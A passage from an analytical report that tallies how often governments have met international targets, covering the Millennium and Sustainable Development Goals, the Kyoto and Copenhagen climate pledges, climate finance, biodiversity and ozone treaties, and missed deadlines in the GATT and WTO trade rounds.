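| Improve the lives of 100 million slum dwellers by 2020 | 100 million | More than 320 million by 2014 | Met early |

On this count the world met five of the 15 targets, or 33 per cent. Hannah Ritchie and Max Roser's *Now it is possible to take stock* (Our World in Data, 2018) counts only three and a half as met: poverty, the gender gap in schools, malaria and other diseases, and the water half of the water and sanitation target.

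Their totals need a correction. They counted 14 targets they could assess, but also wrote that 12 appear in red, the colour for a miss. Three and a half successes out of 14 would leave at most 11 targets with any red. The numbers do fit 15 targets, the number in the first seven goals, with three in green, 11 in red and the water and sanitation target in both colours. Since that target promised both water and sanitation, the strict result is three of 15, or 20 per cent. Half credit for water would raise it to 23 per cent.

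The remaining gap between three and five comes from HIV and slums, which Ritchie and Roser did not count as successes. WHO's *Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)* (2018) reports a 38 per cent fall in new HIV infections, which fits the wording of the promise. Someone who counted people living with the virus instead would see a rise, partly because treatment keeps them alive. The slum target is the weaker success, because the number of people living in slums grew from 792 million to more than 880 million even as 320 million gained better water, sanitation or housing.

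Loose wording made several of the five easier to meet. The promises on HIV and malaria set no minimum size for the decline, so a fall of 1 per cent would have been enough. *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (United Nations, 2026) reports that malaria cases have since risen, from about 59 per 1,000 people at risk in 2015 to about 64 in 2024. Success on water was measured by the share of people with an "improved" source, such as a protected well, whether or not the water was safe to drink.

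The world came closer to some of the numerical targets it missed than to others. Besides 89 per cent of the promised cut in hunger, it achieved 78 per cent of the cut in child mortality, 61 per cent of the improvement in sanitation and, by 2013, 60 per cent of the cut in maternal mortality. School enrolment made 47 per cent of the gain still needed in 2000. A forecast of real but insufficient progress would have been right for most of these targets.

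### The Sustainable Development Goals in 2026

In 2015 UN members replaced the Millennium goals with 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which contain 169 targets, most due in 2030. The United Nations had enough data to assess 139 of the targets in *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026).

| UN assessment | Share of the 139 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| On track or target met | 15% | 21 |
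| Moderate progress | 21% | 29 |
| Marginal progress | 32% | 44 |
| Stagnation | 17% | 24 |
| Worse than in 2015 | 15% | 21 |

The UN reports that 36 per cent of targets are "on track or making moderate progress". In *The SDG Index and Dashboards*, Fuller, Iablonovski and colleagues (2026), who work with the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a group of research institutions, find that 16.5 per cent are on track. They project that, at current rates, the world will achieve none of the 17 goals by 2030.

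Most of the gap arises because the UN's figure includes 29 targets making "moderate progress". The UN's own key adds "but acceleration needed" to that label, so those targets will be missed unless progress speeds up. Without them, the UN's figure is 15 per cent, slightly below the network's. If the 30 targets without enough data are included in the total, only 12 per cent of the 169 are known to be on track.

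The close match between 15 and 16.5 is partly luck, because the two teams do not measure the same things. Many of the UN's targets have no number, and the network sets its own thresholds for those. For inequality it uses a Palma ratio of 1, meaning the richest tenth receive no more income than the poorest 40 per cent. It also tracks obesity, press freedom and perceived corruption. So a country can do well on one list and badly on the other.

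The change in the UN's headline could mislead a reader who compares reports. Two years earlier, the UN's figure was that 17 per cent of targets were on track (The Express Tribune, 2024). Comparing that with 36 per cent would suggest the share had more than doubled, but the like-for-like change is a fall from 17 to 15 per cent.

These are projections, and four years remain. Progress on some targets could speed up, and others now on track could slip, especially after the fall in aid. A few targets look nearly impossible to meet. Maternal mortality was 197 deaths per 100,000 births in 2023, and the UN calculates that it would have to fall by 14.8 per cent every year to reach the target of 70. Hunger rose from 7.7 per cent of the world's people in 2015 to 8.2 per cent in 2024. Some deadlines have already passed. Governments had promised, for example, to double the poorest countries' share of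 world exports by 2020, but progress by 2024 was still far too small.

### Is a global average the right test?

Most of these verdicts depend on combined figures for the world or for all developing countries. The UN usually weights such figures by population, so a few large countries can determine whether a goal is met. Truthout's *Will the Millennium Development Goals Hit Their Targets* attributes the early success on poverty largely to growth in China and, to some extent, India.

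By Jolly's figures, only seven countries reached the goal of 7 per cent annual growth in the 1990s, but they held 27 per cent of the population of developing and former communist countries because China was one of them. The average for developing countries was 4.7 per cent, below the goal even with China included.

Counting countries can reverse a verdict in either direction.

| Goal | Average | Countries that reached it |
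|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of at least 60 by 2000 | Reached: 65 in developing countries | 124 of 173 (72%) |
| 1% of donors' income to flow to developing countries by 1975 | Reached: 1.17% | 9 of 17 donors (53%) |
| Halve the share of hungry people by 2015 | Missed: 12.9% against 11.7% | 72 of 129 (56%) |
| Child mortality of 25 per 1,000 births or lower by 2030 | Not yet reached: 37.4 in 2024 | 134 of about 200 (67%) |

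The column to use should depend on the wording of the promise. For the goal of halving the proportion of the world's people in poverty, a family that escapes poverty in China counts as much as one in Malawi, so the average is the right test even if one country accounts for most of the reduction. The goals for life expectancy and financial flows applied to every country, so meeting them on average is not enough. Both count as misses in the 5 per cent on-time rate above. Scoring them by the average would give four successes out of 42, or 10 per cent.

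The global average is also of limited use to forecasters, because a single result driven by China is weak evidence of whether governments in general keep their promises. Counting the countries that met a target provides more cases, but they are not independent, since a pandemic or a jump in food prices affects many countries at once.

Countries missed the sanitation half of the water and sanitation target more often than the water half. UN Tribune's *Were the MDGs Successful?* reports that 147 countries met the water half and 95 the sanitation half, but only 77 met both. Progress on the current goals is also uneven. Between 2015 and 2025, Fuller and colleagues' summary score, which runs from 0 to 100, rose by 9.6 points in India and 5.2 in China, but by only 3.1 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which started much lower. Despite fast growth in its large economies, Asia and the Pacific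 is set to miss 103 of 117 measurable targets, according to the UN regional commission findings reported in Scoop's *88% Of Sustainable Development Targets Will Not Be Met In Asia* (2026).

Country counts can also overstate progress, as they did for hunger, by including countries that had little or nothing left to do. The 134 successes include rich countries where child mortality was well below 25 per 1,000 before governments adopted the 2030 target. The success rate among countries that have yet to meet the target is more informative. About 66 were still above 25 per 1,000 in 2024, and the UN expects six of them, or 9 per cent, to get below it by 2030.

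## How often are climate and nature targets met?

Countries have met their own emissions targets more often than the world has met its development goals. Every country that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol complied with its first target. Of 34 countries that made pledges for 2020, between 44 and 65 per cent met them, depending on how imports are counted. Governments have met shared targets less often. Rich countries reached their $100 billion climate finance goal two years late, and governments fully met none of their 20 biodiversity targets for 2020. The main exception among shared targets is the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

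### Kyoto and the countries that stayed

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped the greenhouse gas emissions of 38 developed and former communist countries. Each cap applied to a country's average emissions from 2008 to 2012, usually measured against 1990. Together the caps required a cut of about 5 per cent. A country that exceeded its cap could still comply by buying spare allowances from another member, or credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere.

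The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol and Canada withdrew, which left 36 members. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) used the final data to show that 27 of them emitted less than their caps allowed. The other nine (Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland) exceeded their caps. Their combined excess was only about 1 per cent of the emissions under the caps, according to *Final Kyoto analysis shows 100% compliance* (2016), and they covered it with allowances and credits, so all 36 complied.

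| Countries counted | Credits allowed | Emissions at home only |
|---|---|---|
| The 36 that stayed | 36 of 36 (100%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| All 38 with caps in 1997 | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| The 23 that stayed and were never communist | 23 of 23 (100%) | 14 of 23 (61%) |

The bottom row leaves out 13 former communist countries, all of which were under their caps, because their baseline was very generous. Their heavy industry had collapsed along with the Soviet bloc, and by 1997 their emissions were already 2.2 billion tonnes a year below the baseline. Critics call the resulting spare allowances "hot air". Officially, the 36 members had to cut their joint emissions by 4 per cent. *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) calculates that they would have had to cut them by 22.5 per cent if the former communist countries' baseline had been their 1997 emissions.

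The actual cut was 24 per cent, or 21 per cent without the treaty's special rules on forests and farmland. Without those rules, the members would have narrowly missed the harder target instead of narrowly meeting it. Australia, Italy, New Zealand and Slovenia got under their caps only because of such rules. The rules let Australia add emissions from land clearing in 1990 to its starting level, which raised its allowance by nearly a third of its base-year emissions.

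Purchased credits mattered most to Japan, which had promised a 6 per cent cut. By the end of 2013 it had bought 226 million tonnes of other countries' allowances and 172 million tonnes of project credits. Much of this came from countries with spare allowances that did not result from climate policy. The Czech Republic, Ukraine and Estonia agreed to spend the proceeds on further cuts, which made these purchases better than a simple transfer of allowances. But Ukraine had so many spare allowances that it could approve credits for weak projects without risking its own compliance.

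If Canada had stayed in the Kyoto Protocol, it would have exceeded its cap by 728 million tonnes. Its government said staying in would cost $14 billion, which implies about $20 a tonne. By 2014 credits were selling for around 10 cents, so Morel and Shishlov put the minimum cost at $70–80 million. Canada could not have known that price when it announced its withdrawal in 2011. Still, the treaty allowed countries to leave when they were going to miss their targets, and a success rate based only on those that stayed omits such cases. If the United States and Canada had both stayed and negotiators had removed the surplus allowances known as "hot air", the group would have missed its combined target by about 1.2 billion tonnes a year.

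Michael Grubb, who edited the journal that published the 2016 analysis, argued that full compliance answers critics of international law and raises hopes for the Paris Agreement. Members did comply, but most needed little extra effort to do so. Because the caps covered only a minority of world emissions, the total averaged 41 per cent above its 1990 level from 2008 to 2012.

The protocol's second period, from 2013 to 2020, covered even less. *The Kyoto Protocol was not a failure* (Trio, 2024), a briefing for an environmental campaign group, counts 34 participants with 11 per cent of world emissions. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had dropped out. The participants had to hold their average emissions to 81 per cent of the baseline and held them to 74 per cent. Before credits, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Norway and Switzerland exceeded their limits, Liechtenstein by a tenth of a percentage point.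 The EU, Britain and Iceland met a single shared target, and Australia met its own. Without credits, therefore, 30 of the 34 countries (88 per cent) succeeded, but if the shared target is counted once, two of the six targets (33 per cent) were met.

### The Copenhagen pledges for 2020

The 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen produced no treaty, so countries set their own targets for 2020. *Most countries are struggling to meet climate pledges from 2009* (2024), a University College London summary of its researchers' work, gives the results for 34 of them. Fifteen (44 per cent) met their targets and 12 failed. The other seven (Belgium, the Czech Republic, France, Hungary, Luxembourg, Malta and Poland) cut emissions at home, but partly by importing goods whose manufacture caused emissions abroad. The researchers call these seven the "halfway group" and count them among the 19 countries that did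 not fully meet their commitments.

That test is stricter than the promise because, as *Climate-Change Pledges, Actions and Outcomes* (de Silva and Tenreyro, 2021) points out, the Copenhagen targets covered emissions within a country's own borders. If the seven "halfway" countries met their targets on that basis, as the name suggests, then 22 of the 34 countries (65 per cent) kept their pledges. The lower figure is the better guide to the effect on the climate, since a tonne of emissions does the same damage whether it is released at home or abroad.

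Both rates count the 28 EU members as if each had made its own pledge, but the EU promised one joint cut of 20 per cent from 1990 and then divided the work among its members. It beat that target. According to Trio's figures, emissions from the EU, Britain and Iceland averaged 28 per cent below the baseline in 2013 to 2020. If the EU is counted once, the EU and the United States succeeded while Australia, Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland failed, so two of seven pledgers (29 per cent) met their targets.

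The deadline also fell in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Le Quéré and colleagues (2021) estimate that carbon dioxide emissions in the countries listed under Kyoto fell by about 9 per cent in 2020, after falling by 0.8 per cent a year in the period before. The United States met its pledge to cut emissions by about 17 per cent from the 2005 level only because of the 2020 drop. The US Environmental Protection Agency's inventories put net emissions at 13 per cent below the 2005 level in 2019 and 21 per cent below it in 2020. Without the pandemic, the EU would probably have been the only one of the seven to succeed.

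Germany also narrowly met its own, stricter target for 2020, cutting emissions by 40.8 per cent from 1990 against a goal of 40 per cent. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany sees record greenhouse gas emission fall* reported that the head of the country's environment agency attributed a third of that year's reduction to the lockdowns and said Germany would have missed the target without them. Kyoto's targets were less exposed to such shocks than a single-year target, because they averaged emissions over five and then eight years.

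De Silva and Tenreyro found that 21 of a wider group of 56 countries (38 per cent) had reached their Copenhagen targets by 2018, two years early and before the pandemic. Most of the 21 had set targets that allowed their emissions to rise above the 2010 level. The study used carbon dioxide as a stand-in for all greenhouse gases and included developing countries, so the difference between 38 and 44 per cent does not measure the effect of the lockdowns.

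The two studies also disagree about Japan, which de Silva and Tenreyro list as a success and the London researchers as a failure. Japan originally pledged a 25 per cent cut from 1990. In 2013 it replaced this with a cut of 3.8 per cent from 2005, which would have left emissions slightly above the 1990 level. The studies probably assessed different versions of the target. A forecaster should score the original, because otherwise a government could meet its target by weakening it.

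The Paris Agreement of 2015, which negotiators finished on schedule, replaced these pledges with nationally determined contributions (NDCs). Most NDC targets are for 2030 or 2035, so it is too early to judge whether countries have met them. Many countries filed their latest NDCs late.

### The $100 billion promise

At Copenhagen, developed countries also promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. They later extended the goal to 2025. The OECD has tracked the money since 2015 at the donors' request, and its *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) gives the latest official count.

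| Year | Reported climate finance | Compared with the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $83.3 billion | $16.7 billion short |
| 2021 | $89.6 billion | $10.4 billion short |
| 2022 | $115.9 billion | $15.9 billion over |
| 2023 | $132.8 billion | $32.8 billion over |
| 2024 | $136.7 billion | $36.7 billion over |

Donors met the promise two years late. Developing countries had been told to expect the money in 2020, and Sehr Raheja of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi told Down To Earth in *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* that the delay undermines trust. A donor government could point out that the five years average $112 billion, so the later surpluses outweigh the early shortfalls.

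Climate finance recovered faster than the OECD had expected. The OECD's 2021 scenarios did not show finance reaching its actual 2022 level until 2025. Donors report slowly, so it takes about two years to confirm whether a target was met. The OECD confirmed the 2022 result in May 2024 and does not expect data for 2025 before 2027.

Governments never agreed on what should count toward the goal. OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024* counts aid and loans from individual governments, the rich countries' share of lending by development banks and climate funds, export credits, and private investment that public money helped to attract. The private investment was about $22 billion in 2022 and $30.5 billion in 2024. Without it, the 2022 total would have been $94 billion, and the goal would have been met in 2023, three years late.

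Oxfam objects mainly to the loans, which made up 67 per cent of public climate finance in 2024. Suppose a government lends $100 million on terms that save the borrower $30 million compared with a market loan. The official total rises by the full $100 million, although the borrower must repay the loan. *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026) counts only the $30 million. It also counts only 30 to 50 per cent of the money for most projects with climate as a secondary aim. By this method, developed countries provided between $32.5 billion and $44.5 billion in 2024.

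By that measure, donors were still less than halfway to $100 billion four years after the deadline. Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating "true value" of climate finance by about $100 billion* presents the official figures as inflated, but Kowalzig and colleagues say they are not erroneous and follow the method that developed countries agreed among themselves. The 2009 text promised money from "a wide variety of sources, public and private", which fits the OECD's count better. The OECD's count is the right one for judging whether the promise was kept, and it shows that donors met the goal two years late. Oxfam's estimate is better for judging how much the promise cost the governments that made it.

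At the 2021 Glasgow climate summit, governments urged developed countries to at least double their finance for adaptation, such as flood defences and drought-resistant crops, from 2019 levels by 2025. The OECD puts the public total at $18.8 billion in 2019, so the target is $37.6 billion. By 2024 donors had reached about $31.8 billion, or 69 per cent of the increase needed. Meeting the target required a further 18 per cent rise in 2025, but total adaptation finance had grown by only 3 per cent in 2024. Overall aid then fell by nearly a quarter in 2025, so donors very probably missed the target. Governments have since called for efforts to triple adaptation finance by 2035.

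In 2024, governments meeting in Baku agreed a successor to the $100 billion goal: $300 billion a year by 2035. The old goal included only the rich countries' share of lending by the development banks, but the new one includes all of it. This would have added $20.8 billion in 2024, taking the total to at least $157 billion. Donors were therefore more than halfway to the new goal in the year they set it, partly because of the new counting rule.

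### Biodiversity and forests

Governments agreed 20 targets for nature at a UN meeting in 2010 in Nagoya, in Japan's Aichi prefecture. Most were due in 2020. The targets included habitat loss, overfishing, pollution and protected areas. *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020), by the UN biodiversity convention's secretariat, found that the world had fully achieved none of them and partly achieved six.

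Many of the targets contained several promises, and the secretariat also scored 60 separate elements. Governments had achieved seven of these and made progress on another 38. Thirteen showed no progress or a move in the wrong direction, and the secretariat could not judge the other two. The on-time rate is 0 per cent for whole targets and 12 per cent for elements.

One of the near misses was the promise to protect 17 per cent of the world's land and 10 per cent of its coastal and marine areas. In November 2024 the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation, reviewed several large environmental pledges and reported that just over 17 per cent of land and about 8 per cent of coastal and marine areas were protected. The land target was therefore met a few years late at most. Governments had meanwhile replaced the promise with a much harder one, to protect 30 per cent of each by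 2030. To meet it they would have to protect another 16.7 million square kilometres of land, almost the area of Russia, and 78 million square kilometres of sea.

Forest pledges follow the same pattern of new targets being set before old ones are met. In the New York Declaration on Forests of 2014, governments, companies and campaign groups promised to at least halve the loss of natural forests by 2020 and to strive to end it by 2030. Researchers who track the declaration reported in 2019 that the world had been losing tree cover over 40 per cent faster since 2014 than in the years before. That measure includes some harvested plantations, but excluding them would not turn the increase into the promised halving.

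At Glasgow in 2021, more than 140 countries with over 85 per cent of the world's forests promised to halt and reverse forest loss by 2030. The pledge dropped the intermediate target that the world had just missed, so nobody can declare failure before 2030. WRI found in 2024 that forests were being lost faster than when the countries signed.

### Subsidies, renewables and methane

At Pittsburgh in 2009, the G20 leaders promised to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies "over the medium term". They gave no year and did not define inefficient, so any government could keep a subsidy by calling it efficient. Leaders have repeated the promise many times, but WRI concluded in 2024 that they had never delivered it. Worldwide, government subsidies that hold down fuel prices more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, to a record $1.3 trillion. Comparing those years exaggerates the trend, because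 fuel was unusually cheap in 2020 and very expensive in 2022. Still, the subsidies remain large after 17 years, which is longer than "medium term" usually means.

The EU promised to end its subsidies by 2025, but in late 2024 it was spending more on them than when it made the promise.

At the 2023 climate summit in Dubai, governments agreed to triple the world's renewable power capacity by 2030. They set no starting year, but energy agencies use 2022, which makes the target about 11,000 gigawatts. Capacity grew by 15 per cent in 2024, to about 4,450 gigawatts, and would have to grow by nearly 17 per cent in each of the following six years to meet the target. The International Energy Agency forecast in October 2025 that capacity would reach about 2.6 times the 2022 level by 2030, which would miss the target but deliver 80 per cent of the promised increase.

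The Dubai text also promised to double the yearly rate of improvement in energy efficiency, from 2 to 4 per cent. Progress here has been worse than on renewable power, with the rate at about 1 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, half the starting rate. Much of the difference may be because solar panels have become cheap enough for companies to install them without a pledge.

In the Global Methane Pledge of 2021, countries promised to cut emissions of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, by at least 30 per cent from 2020 to 2030. By late 2024 the pledge had 158 signatories, but China, India and Russia, three of the largest emitters, had not joined. The UN Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that current national plans would cut emissions by about 8 per cent if governments carried them out in full. That is roughly a quarter of the promised cut, so the pledge looks very unlikely to be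 met on time.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the main success in this field. Governments promised to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments first promised to halve CFC use by 1999. As the scientific findings grew more alarming and manufacturers found substitutes, they agreed to end it altogether, by 1996 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

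Most developed countries met the Montreal Protocol's deadline for ending CFC production, apart from small exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. Russia and some other former Soviet states missed it, and Russia stopped production only at the end of 2000, about five years late. Developing countries met their 2010 deadline, again with a few exemptions that the treaty allowed. Rich members paid into a fund to help them.

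The UN usually describes the Montreal Protocol's success by saying that the world has phased out over 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. That figure measures the fall in use of these chemicals since 1990, not the share of countries that complied or deadlines that were met. There has been one known breach since 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The ozone layer is slowly recovering and should return to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

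The Montreal Protocol dealt with an easier problem than climate change, partly because a small number of companies made CFCs and could sell the replacements. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and no comparably small group could agree to stop using them. The protocol's record shows that governments can meet a hard deadline for an environmental problem, but it is weak evidence that they will do so on climate.

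### What became of the voluntary initiatives

Climate summits also launch voluntary initiatives, in which governments, companies, cities and charities sign up to a shared aim. More than 475 appeared between 2015 and 2025, with over 40,000 participants. The Council on Energy, Environment and Water, an Indian research institute, examined 203 of them and found that around 5 per cent had met their goals and more than a fifth had stalled or gone quiet, according to Deccan Herald's *10 Years of Paris Pact* (2025).

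The 5 per cent figure is the share of all initiatives that had finished by 2025, and many of the others were not yet due. More than 53 per cent of the initiatives had no clearly defined target, so they could hardly have been scored as successes. If all of the roughly ten successes came from the 95 or so initiatives that did have targets, the success rate among those would be about 11 per cent, which is still low but about twice the overall rate.

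Only 39 per cent of the initiatives showed continuous activity after they were announced, and about 32 per cent gave occasional updates with little evidence of progress. Just 28 per cent had their own budget. Those that began with clear targets, an organisation and a way of monitoring results made more progress, although this may be because serious backers are more likely to set up all three. Summit hosts have an incentive to announce new initiatives, and the 2023 summit in Dubai alone produced 46.

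### The dated targets together

Twenty-six of the shared targets above have a deadline that has passed and a known result. They are the two Kyoto periods, the $100 billion goal, the 20 Aichi targets, the 2020 forest target and the two CFC deadlines. Governments met three on time (12 per cent): both Kyoto periods, if credits are allowed, and the CFC deadline for developing countries. Counting the Aichi targets as one package gives three out of seven (43 per cent). Both rates cover only promises famous enough for somebody to have checked, so they don't come from a random sample.

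| Target | Due | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto caps, first period | 2008–2012 | All 36 remaining members complied, 27 without credits | None |
| Kyoto caps, second period | 2013–2020 | Met as a group | None |
| Copenhagen emissions pledges | 2020 | 15 of 34 countries met them, seven more "halfway" | Varies by country |
| $100 billion a year in climate finance | 2020 | $83.3 billion in 2020, $115.9 billion in 2022 | Two years |
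| Double adaptation finance | 2025 | 69% of the increase delivered by 2024 | Result expected in 2027 |
| 20 Aichi biodiversity targets | Mostly 2020 | None fully met, six partly | Replaced by targets for 2030 |
| Halve the loss of natural forests | 2020 | Loss increased | Replaced by a target for 2030 |
| Phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies | "Medium term" from 2009 | Not met | 17 years since the promise |
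| End CFC use in developed countries | 1996 | Met by most | About five years in Russia |
| End CFC use in developing countries | 2010 | Met, with small exemptions | None |
| Triple renewable power capacity | 2030 | Forecast to reach 2.6 times the 2022 level | Not yet due |
| Cut methane emissions by 30% | 2030 | Current plans would cut them by about 8% | Not yet due |

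## How often do trade talks end by the promised date?

Governments have opened three rounds of world trade talks with a published end date, and all three missed their dates. The Tokyo Round ended almost four years late and the Uruguay Round three years late. The Doha Round was due to end on 1 January 2005 and has never been completed. Of 14 well-known trade promises made since 1957, governments kept one by its original deadline.

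### Two rounds that ended late

Before the WTO opened in 1995, governments cut tariffs under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, in rounds where every member bargained at once over one large package.

Ministers opened the Tokyo Round in September 1973 and intended to finish in 1975. That was out of reach by the time the first G7-style summit met in November 1975, and the leaders set a new goal of 1977 in the G7's *Declaration of Rambouillet* (1975). They missed that too. In the G7's *Declaration* (1978), issued at Bonn in July, they told their negotiators to finish by 15 December 1978. The negotiators initialled most of the texts in April 1979, four months after that deadline, and closed the round in November, almost four years after the original target.

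The Uruguay Round began in September 1986 and was due to end in December 1990. That deadline was "looming" when G7 leaders met at Houston in July 1990 (Kirton, *The Significance of the Houston Summit*, 1991). The leaders promised to finish by the end of the year, but the closing conference collapsed over farm subsidies. Their 1991 declaration closely resembled the 1990 one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leaders Fail Again to Jump-Start Trade Pact* (1991). In 1992 they made the commitment for a third time (Los Angeles Times, 1992), but in softer words. The text printed in The Independent said they "expect that an agreement can be reached before the end of 1992".

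Officials missed shorter deadlines along the way. Raghavan (1992), a journalist who covered the Geneva talks, reported in April 1992 that negotiators admitted missing "one more deadline". Raghavan (1993) reported that the talks had also missed a mid-January target that the American, British and European leaders had set a month earlier.

Negotiators then met two dates in 1993. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Canada had agreed to settle industrial tariffs by the Tokyo summit in July, and did so after Japan made a last-minute concession on whisky and brandy. The Independent reported that the remaining issues had to be resolved by 15 December, a deadline set by the US Congress. After that, the president would lose the power to submit the deal to Congress for a yes-or-no vote without amendments. The talks ended on 15 December, and ministers signed the agreement in April 1994.

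Deadlines in national law don't reliably work where summit promises fail. Congress had already extended the president's negotiating power once during the round, so the deadline that finally held was a postponed one. The same kind of power expired in 2007 with the Doha Round unfinished.

### The Doha Round, date by date

When ministers launched the Doha Round in November 2001, they set a final deadline and a series of earlier ones. Members first had to agree on formulas, which the WTO calls "modalities", for cutting tariffs and farm subsidies. Each government would then apply the formulas to thousands of products and submit a draft list of its new tariffs. After that, members could check the lists and adopt the whole package.

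The dates come from three WTO pages. One is the general guide to the agenda. *How the negotiations are organized* lists the deadlines set in 2001 as "now missed", and *Doha work programme* covers the new dates that ministers set in Hong Kong in December 2005.

| Date promised | What was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2002 | A way for countries without drug factories to import cheap copies of patented medicines | Agreement in August 2003, eight months late |
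| 31 March 2003 | Formulas for farm tariffs and subsidies | Moved to December 2005 |
| May 2003 | Better rules for settling disputes | No agreement |
| 31 May 2003 | Formulas for industrial tariffs | Moved to December 2005 |
| September 2003 | A register of protected wine and spirit names | No agreement |
| 1 January 2005 | The whole round | Moved to 2006 |
| December 2005 | Both sets of formulas | Moved to 30 April 2006 |
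| 30 April 2006 | Both sets of formulas | No agreement |
| 31 July 2006 | Each country's draft list of new tariffs | Talks suspended that month |
| End of 2006 | The whole round | No agreement |

Members missed all ten dates and eventually delivered only the first item. The September 2003 conference in Cancún ended in deadlock, partly over whether to negotiate on investment, competition policy, government purchasing and customs procedures. In August 2004 members narrowed the talks by dropping the first three topics, according to the WTO guide, but they still missed the deadline five months later.

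By April 2006 some of the people running the talks no longer trusted deadlines. Crawford Falconer, who chaired the farm negotiations, told reporters that "Deadlines have no credibility" and refused to name another. In the same NZ Herald article, New Zealand's trade minister, Phil Goff, said a deal was "still possible and, on balance, it is still likely". The WTO's head, Pascal Lamy, suspended the negotiations three months later.

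Negotiators came close to a deal on the formulas in July 2008 but could not agree on how poor countries might protect their farmers from surges in imports. G20 leaders then aimed to finish the round in 2010. In December 2015 ministers recorded that they no longer agreed on whether the Doha mandate was still in force. On 30 November 2026, almost 22 years after the round was due to end, Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala told WTO members that no negotiating area had returned to substantive talks, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

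The Hong Kong ministers set 2006 deadlines for about 20 tasks, and not all of them were missed. A task force on aid for trade, which only had to write recommendations, delivered them in July 2006 as promised. Most of the missed deadlines were for tasks that required members to agree on tariffs and subsidies.

### The parts that came out separately

Some parts of the Doha agenda became separate agreements, including the Trade Facilitation Agreement (TFA). The best-known list of missed dates is in Raghavan's *Misplaced claims of deadline sanctity for TFA*, published in August 2014 by the Third World Network, a campaign group. Rich countries were accusing India and others of wrecking the WTO by missing one date, and Raghavan wanted to show how many had been missed before. He blamed most of the earlier failures on the United States and other developed countries. He also recalled that Lamy, as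 the EU's trade commissioner, had told members of the European Parliament soon after the 2001 conference that the round would take at least ten years. If so, one of the leading negotiators did not expect to meet the three-year deadline even at the start.

Raghavan's dates for the Doha Round match the WTO's documents, but two of his verdicts need correcting. He counted the promise to end farm export subsidies by 2013 as simply missed. On the WTO's list, that date was "to be confirmed only upon completion of modalities", which members never completed, so it never formally took effect. Ministers had still announced the date, though, and it passed without a ban. They adopted a ban in December 2015. It applied immediately to most subsidies in developed countries and by the end of 2018 to most in developing countries, with longer deadlines for some products and poorer countries.

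The other correction is to Raghavan's claim that developed countries missed their 2006 deadline for ending cotton export subsidies. They largely met it, since the United States abolished its main payment to cotton exporters that August. The promise may not have been the reason, though, because the United States had lost a WTO case over that payment in 2005. Brazil continued to contest American export credit guarantees until the two governments settled in 2014.

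The patent rules took longest. The 2003 agreement on medicines was a temporary waiver, and in December 2005 members decided to write it permanently into the WTO's intellectual property treaty. Two-thirds of the members had to accept the amendment, and the deadline was 1 December 2007. Members extended that deadline five times, finally to the end of 2017. The amendment took effect on 23 January 2017, just over nine years after the original deadline. The delay did little harm, since the waiver stayed in force throughout.

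In 2014, WTO members were due to adopt the legal text of a deal on simpler customs procedures, known as trade facilitation, by 31 July. The US deputy trade representative called the date "fixed and firm". But the consensus rule lets any member, rich or developing, block a decision. India withheld its agreement because it wanted progress on its right to stockpile food, a few other countries raised similar objections, and the date passed. Members adopted the text on 27 November, almost four months late.

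Making the deadline legally binding does not seem to have helped either. The WTO's services treaty required members to bring rules on emergency limits to service imports into effect within three years, by January 1998. Raghavan noted in 2014 that members had not produced any, and they still have not.

Negotiations on fishing subsidies also date from Doha. In 2015 governments promised in the Sustainable Development Goals to prohibit subsidies that contribute to overfishing and end those for illegal fishing by 2020. The pandemic postponed the conference meant to adopt a deal. Ministers reached one in June 2022, about 18 months late, but it mainly covers illegal fishing and stocks that are already overfished, and leaves out the broader rules on building too many boats and catching too many fish. A further attempt failed in December 2024, as The News International's *WTO fails on dispute reforms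 before Trump takes office* reported.

The 2022 agreement came into force in September 2025. Unusually, it will lapse if members have not adopted the missing rules within four years of that date, unless they decide otherwise. Ministers have asked for recommendations in time for their next conference, in 2028.

### Dispute settlement and the 2026 conference

The WTO's system for settling disputes has lacked its appeals body since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. In June 2022 ministers set 2024 as the date for fixing the system. Strictly, they committed only to hold discussions "with the view to having a fully and well-functioning dispute settlement system", wording that the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reform* (2024) repeats. On a literal reading, they kept that commitment by holding the discussions.

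Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), by the trade specialists Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe, follows what happened next. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, began coordinating the talks in February 2023 and produced a full draft text a year later. Within a week he had reportedly lost his post as deputy ambassador, and the talks he was coordinating ended. A new coordinator started in May 2024, but members missed the deadline that December. In Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024), Canada said it regretted the result. Ungphakorn and Wolfe have seen no reported movement since. WTO members had also missed a May 2003 deadline, set by the 2001 Doha declaration, for improving the same dispute rules.

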